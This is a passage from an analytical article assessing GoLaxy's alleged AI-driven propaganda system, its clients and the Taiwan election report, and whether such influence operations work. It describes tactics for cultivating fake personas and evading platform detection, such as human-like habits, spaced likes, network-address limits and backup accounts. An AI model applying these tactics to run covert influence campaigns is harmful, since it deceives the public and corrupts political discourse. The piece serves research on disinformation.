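The laboratory's speaker tells the Academy's leaders that foreign platforms have strict risk controls, and that cultivating bot accounts there on a large scale takes a great deal of money and technical work. The cultivation system's designers also expected trouble, since they planned a separate routine for accounts just out of "safe mode," apparently a restriction imposed by the platform.

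Ohlberg argues that platform detection has forced companies such as GoLaxy to give up bulk automation and imitate human behavior. An account's technical traces and daily habits have to fit its invented owner. This makes it harder for a platform to link the accounts, but each account the operators add takes more work. Ohlberg finds signs in the files that GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook in particular.

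Running a fake account involves waiting while it builds up an ordinary past. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, reports that fake accounts in Taiwan's 2026 local elections began with posts about food, animals and celebrities. During that stage an account does nothing for the campaign, and the operators lose that effort if the platform removes the account.

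Network addresses were another constraint, since a platform has good reason to suspect a single operator when dozens of accounts connect from the same address. In the November 2020 note, the engineers complain that they have too few addresses, which is partly why they want much longer gaps between likes and follows than between posts. Better writing software would not have relaxed this limit, because a like requires no writing.

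The team also had few people for this work. The 2021 plan names 23 people in five fields. Six were to work on automated writing and the best ways to deliver it. Only one was assigned to account cultivation, which the author marked as still in development, though colleagues in other fields may have helped. The laboratory's speaker says the team has done all this without any national project or funding. He was appealing to the Academy's leaders for support, so he had a reason to understate the team's funding, but Ohlberg also lists limited funding among GoLaxy's difficulties.

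Newer language models would make some of this work easier. Ohlberg points out that Chinese operators have lacked staff with good foreign-language skills. DiResta recalled that Russian trolls posing as Americans sometimes gave themselves away by getting the slang wrong, and that they copied other people's posts to avoid this. A good model could solve both problems and write the small talk about food and pets that account cultivation requires. The operators would still need enough network addresses and have to start again whenever Facebook deleted an account.

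## Whether the system was used and whether it worked

GoLaxy and the laboratory almost certainly built parts of GoPro. Their files include internal addresses for a working search tool, and the engineers' complaints about running bot accounts would make little sense if they had none. It is much harder to establish who outside the project had the system, whether they used it, and whether it changed anyone's mind.

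### Who had the system

In the company's pitch script, which is among the GoLaxy files, the speaker tells the Academy's leaders that "some" (部分) of GoPro's technology is already deployed at four state bodies: the Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence bureau of the military's Joint Staff Department, and frontline units of the Strategic Support Force, then the military's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare. He says the technology helps them follow situations, analyze events and guide public opinion. Only guiding opinion involves influencing anyone. He doesn't specify which body received which tools, so his claim would also be true of an agency that had only the monitoring software.

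According to The Online Citizen, a project overview on page 379 of the archive also lists the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army as active clients. Unit 61716, also known as the 311 Base, oversees psychological operations against Taiwan from Fuzhou. It would have the most obvious use for GoPro's fake accounts, but The Online Citizen doesn't report what the unit bought, or when.

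Both pitch speakers ask the Academy's leaders to help them work more closely with the cyberspace and military science bodies. Those bodies may have become clients later, or the overview may count any organization GoLaxy dealt with as a client. The archive's searchable text contains no contract, invoice or acceptance report that would show which is true.

Ohlberg found that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military entities among its clients, and the former US officials said it had partnerships with Chinese spy agencies. Some of these agencies therefore probably bought something from GoLaxy. But the company also sold ordinary monitoring software, so its clients did not necessarily have GoPro.

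The laboratory's speaker is much more modest than the company's. He calls the work "only the first step" of a long march and admits that GoPro still falls short of what the state needs for its struggle over opinion abroad. He mentions no deployments. Since he also says the team had no national funding, perhaps state agencies were trying out parts of the system without paying for them. The design document for the group-analysis module does provide for a trial period in which staff at an unnamed "center" would test the software and report problems.

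The 2021 plan also suggests that the product was unfinished. Its author divides GoPro's development into three phases. In 2020 and 2021, the team would settle the system's basic form. In 2022 and 2023, the "external survival" (外部生存) phase, it would identify its core users and adapt the technology to their needs. From 2024, it would compete for national projects and awards. The planned results for 2021 include ten patents or software copyrights and ten academic papers, but no deployments. If the team still expected to be identifying its core users in 2022, it had probably not already equipped the Ministry of State Security with a complete propaganda system.

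### Hong Kong and the pandemic

The New York Times draws on the documents to describe three campaigns. In the first, it says, GoLaxy picked targets in the argument over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, then spread messages that played down public opposition to the law. The evidence that it spread those messages is thin. The company's speaker says only that, after locking on to targets, one quickly hits back at their false arguments. His sentence has no subject, and Chinese verbs have no tense, so he could be recounting what the team did or describing what GoPro is for.

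The Times' reporters may have found more on the archive's image-only pages. But Benson told Rozenshtein and colleagues that GoLaxy's own documents were the only source for its success in Hong Kong, and that "nobody has objectively analyzed this."

The second campaign was about Zero Covid, China's policy of using lockdowns and mass testing to eliminate every outbreak. The Times reports that GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's handling of the pandemic, partly to raise public support for the policy. In the searchable text, Musk appears only in the company's pitch, where the speaker does not connect him to any Facebook accounts.

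Facebook would also have been an odd choice for winning over people in mainland China, where the government blocks it. The posts would have been better suited to reaching foreigners and the diaspora. The Times judges that they made little difference, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to drop its Zero Covid policy. That is probably right, but the end of the policy is a poor test of the posts, because most of the people protesting against lockdowns in 2022 could not have seen them.

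### The Taiwan report of December 2023

The third case, Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024, is much better documented. On 1 December 2023 GoLaxy issued a weekly report on Taiwanese online opinion under its full company name. Its analysts had counted 634,448 items since 25 November, slightly fewer than the week before. About 85 percent of these were interactions, such as likes, comments and views. The other 94,791 were posts, 66,805 from Taiwanese media and 27,986 from social platforms.

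Most of the report is ordinary campaign analysis, though it clearly favors one side. The analysts follow the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, and its two rivals, the Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party. They credit the Kuomintang's vice-presidential candidate, a media veteran, with reviving its campaign after a proposed alliance between the two opposition parties collapsed. But they also report that only 6 percent of the online reaction was positive when the Kuomintang's presidential candidate, Hou Yu-ih, proposed letting students from the mainland work in Taiwan.

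Their forecasts were partly right. They expected a contest between the DPP and the Kuomintang, which is roughly what happened, but they thought Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party would probably be pushed to the margins, and he won about 26 percent of the vote.

On the last full page, the analysts advise "our side" (我方), so they were writing for a client who shared Beijing's aims. Much of their advice is to watch for government handouts that might help the DPP, follow a dispute over whether Ko's running mate held US citizenship, and plan for a DPP victory. But the final recommendation is to mobilize a "net army" (网军) against the DPP's messages that the Kuomintang was selling out Taiwan and that a services trade agreement with the mainland would mean submitting to Beijing.

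GoLaxy told the Times that it had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. If the report is genuine, that denial is false, because six weeks before the vote the company was advising a client to organize online commenters against one party's campaign.

The recommendation isn't evidence that anyone followed it, or that software would do the posting. The analysts don't draft any posts or say who should write them, and they never mention GoPro. In Taiwan, "net army" commonly refers to organized commenters, who may be people, bots or both. Goldstein and Benson's statement that GoLaxy recommended "bot networks" is probably based on this phrase. If so, "bot networks" is more specific than the original Chinese.

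The report also resembles the briefings for officials that GoLaxy's team, in the planning slides, contrasts with building a propaganda system. The team lists elections in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau and the United States as possible subjects for the briefings. A client could have received a report like this every week without having GoPro. The searchable text includes no later report on what the commenters did.

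### The accounts outsiders found

The most direct evidence that GoLaxy's personas were deployed comes from Doublethink Lab. According to The Online Citizen, its researchers confidently attributed four social media accounts to GoLaxy. They noticed that company engineers named and pictured in the files had followed or befriended two of the accounts. The Online Citizen does not explain what tied the other two to the company. One of the four was still active when Doublethink Lab published its findings.

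The method is reasonable, because few people would befriend an obscure fake account unless they had something to do with it. Befriending the accounts was also a basic mistake for a team that was supposed to be hiding its work. Ohlberg reports that the accounts were at an early stage of development and did not yet appear to be involved in sophisticated campaigns. They are evidence that GoLaxy's staff were creating or testing personas on real platforms, but four undeveloped accounts could hardly have influenced an election.

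There may have been many more accounts, because the laboratory's speaker claimed several hundred and this method would miss any account whose operators kept their own profiles away from it. The former US officials who had seen no GoLaxy operation in the United States also told The New York Times that China largely stayed out of the 2024 presidential race, although it tried to meddle in some local races. Their statement doesn't rule out campaigns in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

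Goldstein and Benson nevertheless wrote in their Salt Lake Tribune essay that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations." On the archive's web page, they say the company "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale." The claim of "scale" is the hardest to justify, because the public evidence from outside the files is only four accounts.

### Why the outcomes settle so little

The outcomes don't show whether GoLaxy succeeded. China abandoned Zero Covid and the DPP's Lai Ching-te (William Lai) won the presidency, which suggests that GoLaxy failed. But the DPP also lost its majority in the legislature, which GoLaxy could present as a success. In Hong Kong, Beijing imposed the security law without a public vote, so it would have taken effect whatever GoLaxy posted.

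To measure GoLaxy's influence, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Benson made this point to Rozenshtein and colleagues about Taiwan, where the DPP might otherwise have won by more. He added that researchers can't start measuring the effect until they can find the personas, and that most of the evidence so far is anecdotal. Taiwanese voters also know that China targets them with propaganda, which may make them harder to influence.

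The New York Times found former officials and experts divided over whether the Taiwan effort worked. James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, who studies Chinese information operations, told the newspaper that GoLaxy was "an incredibly important company" with deep ties to the security services and the military. But he doubted that Chinese operators could do everything they promised, saying "there are not a lot of good examples of success."

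GoLaxy's speaker says that GoPro has produced "certain political effects" in relevant state departments. These departments were his clients or potential clients, so he seems to be claiming that the system impressed Chinese officials. He offers no evidence that it changed opinion in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who has studied how propaganda contractors boast in leaked documents, told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Chinese contractors tend to brag about how many messages they posted, a figure that is easy to report to a boss. When her former team at Stanford examined Chinese networks, most of the accounts had never received a response. She could not recall any viral moment that investigators had traced to a Chinese network.

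DiResta is still worried, and her reasons for concern are stronger than those in the GoLaxy files. AI can now fix some of the mistakes that used to expose fake accounts, such as stolen profile pictures. An image generator can show the same invented person in different places, on vacation with invented children, and a chatbot can keep answering when a real user replies. Meanwhile, she said, platforms have cut the teams that looked for such accounts, and access to X's data, which used to be free, costs $40,000 a month.

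Goldstein worries that software can now do this for each target individually. Benson thinks propaganda could do serious harm without changing an election result. For example, allies who have seen different propaganda might disagree about basic facts during a crisis over Taiwan, and a constant campaign could wear out the officials responding to it.

If they are right, the poor record of earlier Chinese networks is an unreliable guide to newer ones, and the most convincing accounts would be the least likely to turn up in a study. This is a strong argument for better detection, but it doesn't show that GoLaxy succeeded, because researchers would also find nothing if no convincing accounts existed.

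### What similar operations achieved

Better figures are available for other Chinese operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations." According to one report, 300 operators in a single province were working on influence operations at home and abroad. In another, the user wrote that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. This is a poor result, especially since a unit has reason to make its work look good to its superiors.

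In October 2025, the same user tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but a later status report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes on several sites. The YouTube videos they found had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The investigators probably didn't find everything, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

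Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, called the wider Chinese effort "industrialized," according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user reported that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese language model, yet the province employed hundreds of people. That staffing supports Nimmo's description and counts against Benson's claim that human labor no longer limits propaganda.

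Harassment may have worked better than persuasion. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI took these claims seriously. In one case, operators said they had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but not why. Harassment like this might take only a few dozen fake accounts. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone, so if GoPro's operators did "hit back" at Hong Kong's opinion leaders, a survey of public opinion could easily have missed the damage.

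The closest parallel to GoLaxy is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for Americans' higher electricity bills. A work report they uploaded describes Facebook personas with believable daily lives and backup accounts in case the platform removed some. This is very similar to GoLaxy's account cultivation, but most of the posts OpenAI found from this campaign and a second Chinese one got little or no engagement.

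OpenAI does not name the company, and it has an interest in the matter because these campaigns attacked OpenAI and the American AI industry. It also sees only what passes through its own models, so it would find it much harder to spot operators who run a Chinese model on their own servers, and those operators may be more skilled.

An example from a Russian network in OpenAI's February report helps explain the low engagement. One user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six X accounts published one each. The most popular post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote both posts, so the size of the audience probably mattered much more than the writing.

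### Persuading volunteers and reaching strangers

Experiments show that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some participants discussed a real petition with a chatbot that argued for it, while a control group discussed a nonpolitical topic. Those who heard the argument were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign, a large effect for a single conversation. However, the effects on attitudes did not track the effects on actions, so a propagandist who changed someone's opinion of the DPP would not necessarily change their vote.

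Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Personalization had a smaller effect. The more persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. These results weaken the argument that GoLaxy's propaganda would be dangerous because of its profiles. A firm with an open model might gain more from training it to argue well than from collecting the birthdays and locations of 200,000 Hong Kong users.

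Participants in such studies are a captive audience, unlike social media users. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and those talking to a chatbot had up to 500 seconds before the survey moved on. Facebook users may never be shown a stranger's post, and they can scroll past it in a second if they are. The researchers who ran the petition experiment acknowledge that this kind of engagement may be hard to achieve at scale outside a paid survey.

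To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a network of fake accounts showed its posts to a million people, and one in a thousand of them had a conversation like those in the petition experiment. Even if the experiment's full effect carried over, those 1,000 conversations would produce about 128 extra signatures. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and a popular account might do much better, but most of the Chinese accounts that DiResta's team studied never got a reply.

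People might trust a persona more than a chatbot in a survey, because the persona could talk to them for months while posing as a neighbor or a fellow parent. These experiments used short conversations, so they did not test that.
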